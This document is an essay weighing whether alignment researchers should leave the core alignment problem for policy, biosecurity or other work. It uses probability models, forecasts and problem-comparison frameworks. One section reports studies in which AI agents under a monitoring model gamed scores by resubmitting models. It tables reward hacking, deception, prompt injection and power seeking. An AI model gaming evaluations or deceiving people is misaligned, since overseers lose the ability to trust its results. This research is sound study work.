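# Whether AI safety researchers should leave intractable problems for other risk-reducing work

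## The choice and what "intractable" can mean

AI alignment is the task of making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend, including systems more capable than people. Suppose a researcher has worked on it for six years. Their early ideas failed, their later ones turned out to be the same ideas restated, and nothing they have published has brought a solution visibly closer. Should they continue, or move to other work that reduces the risk of catastrophe, such as AI policy or pandemic prevention?

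Alignment researchers most fear a failure with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. An AGI with the wrong aims might kill everyone or permanently take control away from people. Both outcomes fall under existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The field's core problem is how to align AI that is smarter than people. Training a chatbot to decline harmful requests is a smaller task because people can see the chatbot fail and correct it. Adjacent risk work is any work that lowers existential risk in some way other than solving the core problem.

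Choosing is hard partly because nobody has a good measure of progress. Researchers often call the field "pre-paradigmatic", a word that goes back to Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). For Kuhn, a paradigm is the set of accepted achievements from which members of a specialty learn what counts as a problem and as a solution. *Pre-paradigmatic*, a short explainer from the alignment theory group Dovetail, describes a field with no agreed concepts, theories or methods, but with rough agreement about which phenomena need explaining. According to *A newcomer's guide to the technical AI safety field*, there is less agreement than that, because researchers lack a common description of the problem itself, and some suspect the field will never settle on one.

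This affects how a researcher should interpret failure. Kuhn describes how eighteenth-century scientists repeatedly failed to derive the moon's observed motion from Newton's laws. Some proposed changing the law of gravitation, but the scientific community kept it, and in 1750 one scientist worked out how to apply it correctly. They had some reason to persist, because scientists who share a paradigm can assume that their problems have solutions and that they fail only for lack of ingenuity. An alignment researcher can't assume this, so six years without progress might be because of the researcher, the method, or the problem itself.

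### Three claims inside one word

People who call alignment intractable may mean that it has no solution, that a solution will come too late, or that they themselves will not find one. A researcher can believe one of these without believing all three, and each has different implications for what they should work on.

One meaning of "intractable" is that no solution exists. Pressing problems may have none. Kuhn gives a cure for cancer and a lasting peace as examples, and compares such cases to a jigsaw whose pieces come at random from two different boxes. *Why Solving Alignment Is Likely a Category Mistake*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the difficulty with alignment lies in deciding what the AI should be aligned to. If a small group decides, its blind spots become everyone's operating principles. If the designers appeal to objective morality, or to what humanity would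 want if it knew more and thought longer, they rely on something nobody has managed to specify. If they leave the question to the AGI, they cannot check its answer without already trusting it.

This objection is serious for ambitious kinds of alignment but much weaker for modest ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's most pessimistic writers, sets a very low standard in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He would accept a powerful AGI that carried out one enormous engineering task with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people. Meeting that standard does not require moral philosophers to agree about anything, so the argument about targets leaves open whether people could build an AGI that merely does not kill them.

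A commenter on *Focus on the Hardest Part First*, a post about how to order research, gives an economic reason to doubt that an AI can be made to act in its owner's interest. The task is a version of the principal-agent problem, the difficulty of making an employee or official serve the person who appointed them. A large part of the world economy goes toward limiting the harm from agents who can't be fully trusted, and anyone with a robust solution could capture trillions of dollars. No one has done so, which suggests that the problem is extremely hard. This is weaker evidence that it is impossible, because employers have never been able to inspect or retrain an employee's mind, while AI developers have at least some access to the systems they train.

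If alignment has no solution, neither more time nor more talent would help, and a twenty-year pause would only delay the catastrophe by twenty years. The work worth doing would be to permanently prevent anyone from building AGI. Alignment research would still be valuable if it tried to prove that alignment is impossible, because a proof would give governments a much better reason for a ban than a researcher's discouragement does. The post's author says in the comments that people should switch if someone proves the blocking part of a problem impossible, but nobody has such a proof for alignment. A researcher who leaves because they believe alignment is impossible is therefore acting on a probability, and should be able to say roughly what it is.

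Yudkowsky makes the more defensible claim that a solution will come too late. He denies that alignment is impossible in principle. If a textbook arrived from a hundred years in the future, he writes, people could probably use it to build an aligned superintelligence within six months. He gives the example of the sigmoid, a fragile function that most neural networks used for decades, although it transmits training signals badly through many layers. The replacement that works far better just takes the larger of a number and zero, yet the field took decades to find and adopt it. The right ideas for alignment may be as simple and take as long to find.

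Yudkowsky thinks the delay is fatal for two reasons. The first is that computing hardware spreads and algorithms improve, so weaker and weaker actors become able to build a dangerous AGI. The second is that researchers must succeed on what he calls the "first critical try". They can learn from weak systems, but an error with a system powerful enough to kill everyone would leave nobody to correct it. Kraus (2025), reviewing a later book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, recalls Yudkowsky's conclusion that humanity "isn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard". He published it in April 2022, ostensibly as an April Fool's joke. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that had pursued the core problem and later moved its main effort to policy and public communication.

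Anyone who accepts this view has reason to buy time. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* classes tests of AI models for dangerous abilities with governance, because they buy time and do not directly attack the technical problem. But the extra time only helps solve that problem if somebody works on it. Suppose that alignment needs forty more years at the present pace and that dangerous AGI is ten years away. A treaty that delays AGI by ten years leaves the research twenty years short. Doubling the pace of research, with no treaty, leaves it ten years short. With both, the research finishes just as dangerous AGI arrives. If every alignment researcher left to work on the treaty, people would gain ten more years before dangerous AGI, which has some value, but alignment would remain unsolved.

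Even then, the extra years do not remove the problem of the first critical try. They give researchers longer to experiment on weaker systems, which helps to the extent that weak systems fail in the same ways as strong ones. Yudkowsky also thinks that restraint among the leading developers would only postpone the deadline, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped worldwide. On that view, buying time differs little from outright prevention, because a long enough delay needs most of the same measures as a ban.

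"Intractable" can also mean only that a particular researcher will not find the solution. A topologist who gives up on a conjecture has learned something about herself and perhaps about her methods, but not whether the conjecture is true. Similarly, an alignment researcher's poor prospects are a reason for someone else to do the work, not for giving the problem lower priority. If alignment was the most valuable thing for somebody to work on, it still is, and the researcher who leaves should want a more suitable person to take over the job and the unfinished notes. Helping that to happen, by recruiting, teaching or raising money, may be the best use of what the leaver knows. Moving to biosecurity may also be right, but because of what this person can do there. Giving the reason as "alignment is hopeless" would be false, and harmful if it persuaded abler colleagues to leave too.

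Years without progress fit all three claims about equally well. They also fit a fourth possibility, that the problem is merely hard and the researcher is doing about as well as anyone could expect. Other evidence distinguishes these possibilities better. If colleagues with similar training are making progress, the researcher may be a poor fit for the problem. If nobody is, and the approaches seem to fail for one underlying reason, that reason is worth studying because it might lead to an impossibility result. If the field advances steadily but slowly while AI companies advance fast, it is more likely that a solution would come too late. All these judgments are shaky in a field without agreed standards, and a tired researcher is not well placed to make them alone.

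### Terms for comparing problems

People who want to do the most good with their careers usually compare problems on three features and then consider their personal fit. Importance is how much good would come from solving the whole problem. Tractability is the share of the problem that a given percentage increase in effort would solve. Neglectedness is how little effort the problem already receives. One more researcher enlarges a field of ten by a tenth, but a field of ten thousand by only a ten-thousandth. Personal fit is how productive a person would be in a field compared with others who might do the work.

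"Share of the problem" is hard to apply to alignment because people disagree about whether a partial solution has any value. *Focus on the Hardest Part First* describes a research plan that works only if its parts A, B and C all succeed. If C turns out to have no solution, effort on A is wasted, even if progress on A was quick and pleasant. In the comments, the author applies this to alignment without qualification, saying that an AI built on ninety per cent of the necessary understanding would still kill everyone. The commenter who raised the principal-agent problem disagrees, arguing that good work on A and B might strengthen an imperfect version of C or combine with something nobody has thought of yet. The commenter also considers it uncertain that one misaligned system would seize control as the author assumes. Someone who sides with the author would read tractability as the increase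 in the *chance* of a complete solution, while someone who sides with the commenter could also count the harms that partial progress prevents. Two researchers could therefore agree on every technical fact about their own results and still value them very differently.

Two of the three claims about intractability, "no solution exists" and "the solution will come too late", concern the problem's tractability, though the second concerns it only up to a certain date. The third, "I will not find it", concerns the researcher's personal fit and doesn't change how tractable the problem is.

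### Older advice on choosing problems

Scientists were advising one another on this choice long before AI safety was a research field. Richard Hamming, a mathematician who spent three decades at Bell Labs, gave the best-known version of the advice in a 1986 talk, "You and Your Research". He urged his listeners to ask what the important problems in their fields were, and why they were not working on them. He did not count time travel, teleportation or antigravity as important problems, even though solving them would have enormous consequences, because nobody had a reasonable attack on them. His definition of importance therefore included tractability, in the sense used above.

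The British biologist Peter Medawar had said something similar in *The Art of the Soluble* (1967), where he wrote that if politics is the art of the possible, research is the art of the soluble. *Proper Studies and the Art of the Soluble* (Taylor, 1991) quotes the passage, which includes the maxim "Good scientists study the most important problems they think they can solve." Medawar added that nobody admires a scientist for failing at problems beyond his competence. But he also advised that anyone who wants to make important discoveries must study important problems, as Chemistry World's *Why working on something that's just 'interesting' is not enough* quotes him. Both men would probably have told our researcher to find a way to attack the core problem or work on a different one.

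In most of science, it is sound to leave intractable problems alone because they can be solved later. A physicist can leave antigravity to a later generation with better tools. Kuhn credits part of the speed of normal science to this freedom, though he notes that it can also cut a community off from socially important problems that do not fit its tools. The core problem of alignment cannot be postponed in the same way, because if someone builds a misaligned AGI in fifteen years, a solution in year sixteen will be too late.

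The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the general point in *Superintelligence*, his 2014 book on the dangers of advanced AI. *Superintelligence 29*, a reading-group post on its last chapter, summarises his argument that the value of a discovery lies in having the information sooner. Timing matters a great deal for AI safety but hardly at all for many questions in mathematics and philosophy, which better-equipped successors can answer. Bostrom therefore favours time-sensitive problems over timeless ones. In keeping with Hamming's view, he adds that the work should be "elastic to our efforts", meaning that extra effort should produce a good deal of extra result.

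Those two recommendations can diverge, and the same post contains an example. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, was explaining in an interview why he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil. He compared it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, which might be a real problem in hundreds of years but which nobody could work on productively yet. If AGI were centuries off, waiting would be sensible. But a reader objected in a comment under the post that overpopulation on Mars would be obvious when it happened, whereas the moment when technical work on AI safety becomes possible might pass unnoticed, or might come only after it was too late to act.

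A deadline therefore weakens Medawar's advice in one way and strengthens it in another. Somebody may have to start before a reasonable attack exists, since developing one takes years. But a deadline also makes it worse to persist with a hopeless approach, because a researcher who spends the last ten years before AGI on one might have spent that time trying to delay AGI.

### Where researchers go

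Researchers who leave the core problem usually move to one of five kinds of work, some closer to it than others. Policy work includes drafting rules for AI companies, designing inspections and negotiating limits between countries, and it suits someone who thinks alignment will come too late or never. Narrower technical work stays closer to the original subject. Researchers study the internal workings of existing models or test them for dangerous abilities, though critics suspect some of them of the streetlight effect, choosing problems because they are easy to work on. Biosecurity, the prevention of and defence against natural and engineered pandemics, addresses a different existential risk. Human intelligence amplification aims to raise people's cognitive ability by biological or technical means so that abler people can solve alignment; *Superintelligence 29* lists cognitive enhancement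 among Bostrom's possible projects. Some researchers take jobs in industry, either at an AI company, where they may influence how it builds its systems, or at an ordinary firm, where they can donate part of their earnings to those still working on the problem.

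## How long to keep working on a problem of unknown difficulty

Whether a researcher should make one of these moves depends partly on what they would achieve by staying, which depends on how much more work alignment needs. A charity that wants to give every child a laptop can estimate the cost fairly well. But nobody can say, even to within a factor of ten, how much work it would take to build an economical fusion reactor, to settle the Goldbach conjecture (that every even number above two is the sum of two primes), or to write down a concrete description of human values. Owen Cotton-Barratt gives these examples in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and offers a model for estimating the chance of success despite this uncertainty.

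### A model for problems nobody can size

Cotton-Barratt assumes that a problem has a fixed difficulty, D, and that D units of effort produce the whole solution while anything less produces nothing. He admits that real research also depends on luck and the quality of the effort. Applying the assumption to alignment also means accepting the disputed claim that partial progress, even ninety per cent of a solution, has no value.

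The model spreads probability over a range of values for the problem's difficulty, D, from x, the least effort that might plausibly be enough, to y, the most that the problem might need. It is meant for people so unsure of D that, as a rough test, they would put no more than a 30% chance on it lying within any given tenfold range. For someone that unsure, Cotton-Barratt treats D as log-uniform, so it is as likely to lie between 10 and 20 as between 1,000 and 2,000.

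On a logarithmic scale the range has length ln(y/x), and effort up to z covers ln(z/x) of it. The chance of having succeeded by then is the share covered:

chance of success by effort z = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

Doubling z always adds ln 2 to the top of the fraction, so each doubling of total effort brings the same expected gain, a pattern called logarithmic returns. For a single problem, only the expected returns follow this pattern, because the actual return is zero until total effort reaches D, when the full benefit arrives. For a whole field, which contains many problems of different difficulty, Cotton-Barratt suggests that actual returns are often roughly logarithmic too.

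Now suppose people have spent z units without success, and would have recognised a solution if they had found one. D must be larger than z, so the remaining range has length ln y − ln z. One more unit of effort covers a length of about 1/z, which gives:

chance that the next unit succeeds = 1 / (z(ln y − ln z))

These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured these quantities for alignment. Suppose the core problem could take anywhere from one researcher-year (x = 1) to ten thousand (y = 10,000), and the field has spent a hundred without success (z = 100). The range covers four factors of ten, each with a 25% chance of containing the required effort, so it passes the 30% test. The first hundred researcher-years have used up half the prior probability, since ln 100 is half of ln 10,000. The next researcher-year has a 0.22% chance of success. Spending another hundred, which would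 double the total effort, has a chance of ln 2 / ln 100, or 15%.

So far the example assumes that a solution exists. In a follow-up essay, Cotton-Barratt allows for problems that may have none. Suppose the researcher started out thinking there was a 20% chance that alignment is impossible. If it is impossible, failure so far was certain. If it isn't, failure so far had a 50% chance. The probability that it is impossible is now 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or one third, and the next doubling is worth two thirds of 15%, which is 10%. The same assumptions give these figures at other stages:

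| Researcher-years spent without success | Chance that the problem is impossible | Chance that the next year solves it | Chance that doubling total effort solves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | 1.1% | 7.5% |
| 100 | 33% | 0.14% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 0.02% | 15% |

The last column rises as the failures pile up because y stays fixed, so if a solution exists, less of the range is left for it. But each doubling also takes ten times as much work as the one in the row above, and nobody knows y. Cotton-Barratt considers an alternative, the Pareto distribution, which has no upper limit. If we set it to give the same 0.22% chance of success in the next year at z = 100, and assume the problem is solvable, each doubling has a 14% chance of success however long people have been failing.

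The estimate is not very sensitive to y. Raising y from 10,000 to 100,000 only lowers the value of the next doubling from 10% to 7%. Cotton-Barratt concludes that, for a problem that is soluble and might be easy, guesses about how hard it could be will rarely change the answer by more than a factor of ten or so. It matters much more whether the problem is soluble and whether present effort is near the range where success is plausible. Interstellar travel may be possible, for example, but no amount of spending will achieve it soon. Yudkowsky, who thinks alignment is possible in principle but far beyond present work, would presumably put x well above 100 and expect almost nothing from the next doubling. Someone unsure whether he is right can use the log-uniform model, but it offers no reason for someone confident in his view to change their mind.

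### What to conclude from failure

A hundred researcher-years of failure raised the probability that the problem was impossible only from 20% to 33%. On the same assumptions, raising it to 90% would take about 7,700. A convincing argument that every approach must fail for the same reason could raise it much faster. A single failed experiment usually shows only that one version of an idea doesn't work.

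The calculation also depends on whether people can recognise success, which is doubtful in alignment. Researchers can't safely test a method on an AI powerful enough to kill everyone, so somebody may already have published an idea that would work, and nobody could tell. The lack of an accepted solution is therefore weaker evidence that the problem is hard than it would be in mathematics, where other people can check a proof.

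One person's failure shows even less about the problem. The researcher from the start has spent six years on alignment. If those six are among the field's hundred, then without them the probability that the problem is impossible would be 33.0% instead of 33.3%. If her own disappointments have made her much more pessimistic than that, she is treating a small part of the evidence as most of it.

Her failure to solve the problem doesn't show much about her ability either. If the problem is soluble, an average researcher has about a 1.3% chance of solving it in the next six years, and someone twice as productive has about a 2.5% chance, so both will almost certainly fail. To judge her personal fit, she has to look at smaller results, such as whether colleagues build on her work or whether she spots the flaw in a proposal sooner than they do. These results are a poor guide to the problem as a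 whole because, as Cotton-Barratt points out, one sub-question may account for nearly all of the difficulty.

### Adding a deadline

In a follow-up essay, Cotton-Barratt assumes that people will eventually solve a soluble problem, so extra work mainly brings the solution forward. For fusion, he supposes that the world spends $5 billion a year, that a solution would be worth $1 trillion a year, and that there is a 50% chance of success by the time total spending reaches a hundred times what it is today. Each extra dollar would then return about $22, because the benefits would start slightly sooner.

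This way of counting doesn't work for alignment if AGI is coming, since only effort spent before AGI counts. We therefore need the chance that D lies between z, the effort so far, and Z, the total effort by the time AGI arrives. If a solution exists, that chance is ln(Z/z) / ln(y/z).

Suppose fifty people work on the core problem. If AGI is two years away, they will bring the total from 100 researcher-years to 200, and the chance of a solution is 10%, allowing as before for the possibility that the problem can't be solved. If AGI is ten years away, they will reach 600, and the chance is 26%. If one of the fifty leaves now, the chance falls by 0.15 percentage points with the two-year deadline and by 0.24 with the ten-year one. An early deadline makes success less likely, but it makes each remaining year of the researcher's work about three times as valuable, because the rest of the field will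 have done less work by then. These figures probably make the two-year case look better than it is, because some research has to happen in sequence, and fifty people can't always do in two years what ten could do in ten.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI good enough to replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, according to *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* in Tom's Guide. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using OpenAI's and Google's internal data, that the real research tasks AI can complete are much shorter than such forecasts imply, which would give safety researchers more time.

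These dates change quickly. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. The November forecast followed an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in earlier years. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence for that estimate, so outsiders can't check it. But alarming forecasts may still be right. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored predictions against the last eighteen months of progress and found that both superforecasters and AI experts had expected too little.

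In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He advises against plans that need time beyond 2027 and against plans that fail if AGI takes longer. A researcher can follow this advice by averaging the chance of success over several possible AGI dates. If she thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive in two years or in ten, the field's chance of success in the example is 18%, and her staying adds about 0.19 percentage points.

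### Whether AI labour changes the estimate

AI systems might supply much of the missing effort. If their work counted in full and raised the total from 100 to 1,000 researcher-years before AGI, the chance of a solution in the example would be one in three.

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested how well AI can do one kind of alignment research. Agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour that public benchmarks already measure. Four agents first surveyed the literature, then five others worked in parallel on one behaviour at a time. Each of the five proposed a training method and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any result. A monitoring model checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as copying answers from a stronger AI. The agent then trained a small open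 model for about half an hour, and a separate program scored it. The agents could read one another's results and kept trying for up to 48 hours.

The score is the share the method closed of the gap between the original model's performance and a perfect one, combined over three to five benchmarks. A method that brought no improvement on one of the benchmarks scored zero overall.

| Alignment failure | What the model does wrong | Share of the gap closed |
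|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Games a stand-in for the goal | 96% |
| Deception | Asserts under pressure what it has reason to think false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions planted in the data it reads | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with harmful requests in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Writes differently about different demographic groups | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Discloses or uses personal details improperly | 57% |
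| Power seeking | Does harm to gain an advantage it doesn't need | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Sounds sure when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives up a true answer to agree with the user | 26% |

For all ten failures, the top method also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also collected ideas for seven of the failures from 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after about six hours on average. The comparison was uneven because the people could not revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Still, an agent cost only about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers received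 $150. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

The methods may also have had side effects. Anthropic's summary of the study says that the fixes did not degrade the models' capabilities, but in the full report, scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by about 10 to 12 percentage points in five of them. The methods still passed because the test was too small to distinguish drops of that size from chance. Chen and colleagues write that their check rules out a collapse in capability but does not show that capability is unchanged. They also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted the same model hoping for a luckier score.

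The study hardly tests the core problem. People already knew how to measure these ten failures, and most of the models involved were far weaker than the agents. In the closest test, one Claude model, Sonnet 5, corrected an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. It closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. But people can still judge whether Opus 4.8's behavior went wrong, which they may not be able to do with an AI much smarter than they are.

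In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker one as its teacher. The weak teacher stands in for people, and the strong student for an AI smarter than they are. A score of 0 means the student does no better than its teacher, and 1 means it does as well as it possibly could. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in a week. After five more days and about $18,000, the copies of Claude reached 0.97. But when Anthropic tried the best method on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, it found no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic chose the problem because it has a single objective score, and says most alignment problems are less neat.

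In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026) explain why a missing score matters so much. They worry about research tasks where human judgement is systematically wrong, such as deciding what an honesty test on today's models implies about a much more capable successor, or combining fifty reassuring results that may all depend on the same mistaken assumption. If developers train agents to produce research that people approve of, the errors that remain will tend to be the ones people miss. Later experiments expose such errors in most sciences, but in alignment the first sign might be that a company has released a dangerous system because its safety assessment looked convincing. Agents could make these errors without intending to deceive anyone.

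Mathematics doesn't have this difficulty with checking, and AI seems to have advanced much faster there. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge have used a language that lets a computer verify each step to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which people had been trying to prove since 1859. If the proof stands, it is a good example of how little a long run of failures shows about whether a problem can be solved. It doesn't show that AI will do equally well on problems where nobody can check the answer.

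AI labour should raise the estimate, but by much less than a count of agents suggests. Suppose half the work on the core problem is experiments with clear scores and the other half is judgement that only people can supply. Even if AI made the experiments instant and free, the research would go only twice as fast. In the time people alone would have done a hundred researcher-years of work, people with AI would do two hundred, and the chance of success in the example would rise from 10% to 16%. But the same AI is also speeding up the development of AGI. Chen and colleagues themselves expect that alignment might improve more slowly than capabilities, because feedback on capabilities is easier to get.

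AI labour affects some researchers' choices more than others. Researchers who improve benchmark scores by hand should probably stop, because they are competing with AI agents that cost $4 an hour. Working out what the benchmarks should measure has become more useful, since Anthropic now sees evaluation design as the main bottleneck.

### Finding out early whether a project will fail

A researcher who decides to continue can still waste less time by choosing which part of the problem to work on first. For projects with several parts, each of which may fail, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt (2018) recommends in *Research as a stochastic decision process* starting with the part that gives the most information per unit of time, which may be neither the easiest nor the hardest. *Focus on the Hardest Part First* instead recommends starting with the hardest part.

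Suppose a plan works only if two independent parts both succeed. Part A takes ten months and has a 30% chance of success. Part B takes two months and has a 50% chance. A researcher who starts with B goes on to A only half the time, so the project takes 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 7 months on average. Starting with A takes 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 10.6 months on average. B should come first, even though A is harder, because if B fails, the project ends after two months.

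This calculation assumes the researcher learns whether a part has failed only at the end of that part. If failures can show up at any time, Steinhardt compares failure rates instead. A part's failure rate is −ln(chance of success) divided by the time the part takes. The rate is 0.35 a month for B and 0.12 for A, so B still comes first.

A short test can save more time than putting A and B in a better order. If one month of preliminary work on A would expose half of the cases in which A will fail, then doing that work first, then B, then the rest of A (which still takes ten months) brings the average down to about 5.6 months. The test might be a search for a counterexample, or a trial under unrealistically favourable conditions, since the researcher can drop an idea that fails even then.

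The order doesn't change the plan's 15% chance of success, but it does change how many plans a researcher can try before a deadline. In three years she could try about five such plans if she starts with B, and about three if she starts with A. If the plans failed independently, the chance that at least one would work would rise from 39% to 56%. Plans for solving the core problem surely have much lower chances than 15%, and they may well fail for a shared reason, in which case trying more of them helps less. When a plan fails, she should find out why before starting the next, since the same obstacle may rule out several others.

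It can also be a mistake to work on the hardest part. A commenter on *Focus on the Hardest Part First* would first ask whether there is any reason to think the whole problem is solvable, and whether people could get most of the benefit without solving that part. The benefit of solving alignment is a lower risk of catastrophe, and a treaty or better pandemic defences might also lower that risk.

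## Comparing the core problem with other fields

Even a small chance of solving alignment could be worth more than a good chance of achieving something less important. The researcher therefore has to compare what she adds by staying with what she would add elsewhere, for example in pandemic prevention. The usual method comes from 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*. 80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that gives career advice, and it multiplies importance, tractability and neglectedness (it calls the first two scale and solvability):

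good per extra person = (good done / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % more effort) × (% more effort / extra person)

When the three fractions are multiplied, "% of problem solved" and "% more effort" cancel, which leaves the good done per extra person. The choice of problem boundary doesn't affect this result, as long as the boundary is the same for all three factors. But alignment and AI risk are different problems, so a researcher who gives alignment a tractability of zero hasn't yet scored AI risk. A treaty against building AGI, for example, could lower that risk without solving alignment.

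The product measures what the next person adds, which may be much less than the average person in the field adds. In the earlier example, fifty alignment researchers with ten years until AGI together have a 26% chance of finding a solution, or 0.52 percentage points each. If one leaves, the chance falls by only 0.24 points, because in most cases where fifty people would succeed, forty-nine would too. Cotton-Barratt says something similar about research funding. The average would be the right figure only if research that people don't do now could never happen later.

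Suppose, using invented but not absurd numbers, that there is a 25% risk that AI destroys humanity's prospects and a 2% risk that a pandemic does, and that solving either problem would remove its risk entirely. Assume also that fifty people work on alignment and five hundred on preventing such pandemics, and that in both fields doubling the effort would solve 10% of the problem. The next 1% of effort would then solve about 0.14% of the problem in each field.

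| | Alignment | Pandemic prevention |
|---|---|---|
| Importance: risk removed per 1% solved | 0.25 points | 0.02 points |
| Tractability: share solved per 1% more effort | 0.14% | 0.14% |
| Neglectedness: extra effort from one more person | 2% | 0.2% |
| Risk removed by one more person | 0.07 points | 0.00056 points |

One more person does 125 times as much good in alignment as in pandemic work. 80,000 Hours has only "a reasonable level of confidence" in a comparison when one problem scores at least a hundred times higher than the other. If only fifty people worked on pandemics, the ratio would be 12.5, which 80,000 Hours would treat as close. The essay *Against neglectedness* argues that the 80,000 Hours method gives neglectedness too much weight. 80,000 Hours counts neglect in a problem's favour only when other people have bad reasons for ignoring it.

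### How much tractability can vary

Anyone who calls alignment hopeless will object to the second row of the table, so it matters how far apart the two figures could be. In 80,000 Hours' scoring table, doubling the effort on a problem could solve anywhere from 0.01% of it to all of it, a ten-thousandfold range. Thomas Kwa (2022) argues in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* that the range is usually much narrower.

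Kwa's baseline is a problem with a 10% chance of being solved by one doubling of effort. A problem ten times less tractable would have a 1% chance per doubling. Under logarithmic returns, people would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the present effort, for an expected 10% of the solution. Kwa thinks few solvable problems are that hard. He writes that with a thousand times the resources, humanity would have a much better than 10% chance of starting a colony on Mars or proving the Riemann hypothesis. A single doubling would solve a problem ten times more tractable than the baseline, but important, neglected problems of that kind are rare. So most problems worth considering are within a factor of ten of the baseline, and their tractability differs by at most a hundredfold.

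The argument depends on logarithmic returns, which a commenter on the post calls "essentially an ignorance prior", an assumption for people who know little about how a problem is structured. The log-uniform model in the previous section also assumes this ignorance. When COVID-19 appeared, nobody had yet spent anything on a vaccine for it. Doubling spending from $1 million to $2 million would have given no appreciable chance of success, since $2 million can't pay to distribute a vaccine to billions of people, but doubling it from $100 billion to $200 billion would have. People could see in advance that the second doubling would help far more than the first.

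Early spending can still help by attracting more money later, but the commenter thinks this hardly mattered for COVID, because large sums were obviously coming whatever the first million achieved. It might matter more for alignment, because a small field that finds a promising method could attract funding it would otherwise never get.

Yudkowsky would presumably say that alignment is like the vaccine at $1 million, but people knew roughly what trials, factories and distribution cost, and nobody has a similar list of costs for alignment. Young fields may also do better than the logarithmic rule predicts. Cotton-Barratt cites work by Roland Wagner-Döbler, who found that the number of first-rate contributors to a mature field grew roughly with the logarithm of the total number of contributors. In new fields it grew with the square root of the total, so doubling the total gave about 1.4 times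 as many first-rate contributors. Cotton-Barratt doubts that this count measures progress well, so Wagner-Döbler's finding is only weak evidence that an extra alignment researcher is worth more than the logarithmic rule implies.

Kwa allows for exceptions. Some problems have nearly linear returns, such as clearing rubbish from a garden, where each hour of work removes about the same amount. Others may be impossible. For some, such as teleportation, nobody knows how to proceed, and researchers can only study related subjects and hope that one of them suggests an approach. A commenter reports that MIRI sees alignment this way, with no "promising angle of attack on the core problem".

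Two commenters also disagree about how much failure it takes to justify that view. Their example is a high-school student who has spent a hundred hours on a maths problem without solving it. One commenter would put the chance of success in the next hundred hours above 1%, even if the problem looks very hard, because the student might find a trick. The other thinks less than 1% is reasonable if the student has tried every tool they know and can't learn new ones. The second commenter compares this with alignment, where twenty people working half-time for five years would have put in 100,000 hours without agreeing on a solution. But a research field can bring in new people and new mathematics, so it is less likely than one student to run out of things to try.

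Under Kwa's argument, extreme difficulty makes alignment only about ten times less tractable. Someone who calls alignment hopeless therefore has to claim that it is impossible or that nobody has a plan of attack, and be very sure of it. Suppose a researcher is 90% sure of this, but thinks that otherwise alignment has the baseline tractability. Doubling the effort then still has a 1% chance of success, so her pessimism makes alignment only ten times less tractable. To outweigh the 125-fold advantage in the table, she would have to be more than 99.2% sure.

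Poor personal fit could still justify a move. *A pseudo mathematical formulation of direct work choice* (2022) gives the example of someone who can't find a job in the field and so can contribute almost nothing to it.

### How one risk affects the value of reducing another

So far the comparison has treated each risk on its own. But a person whom a pandemic vaccine saves may still die when someone builds a misaligned AGI. If a is the risk from AI, b is the risk from a pandemic, and the two are independent, then:

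chance of surviving both = (1 − a)(1 − b)

Cutting b by one percentage point raises this chance by (1 − a) points. Cutting a by one point raises it by (1 − b) points. With b at 2%, the gains are:

| Risk from AI (a) | Gain from cutting pandemic risk by one point | Gain from cutting AI risk by one point |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 points | 0.98 points |
| 25% | 0.75 points | 0.98 points |
| 50% | 0.50 points | 0.98 points |
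| 95% | 0.05 points | 0.98 points |

Pandemic prevention improves the chance of long-term survival only if AI doesn't kill everyone anyway. If someone puts the chance of AI killing everyone at 95%, then by their estimate moving to biosecurity does a fifteenth as much for long-term survival as it would at 25%. This weakens despair about AI as a reason for moving, because the move achieves less the more likely AI is to kill everyone.

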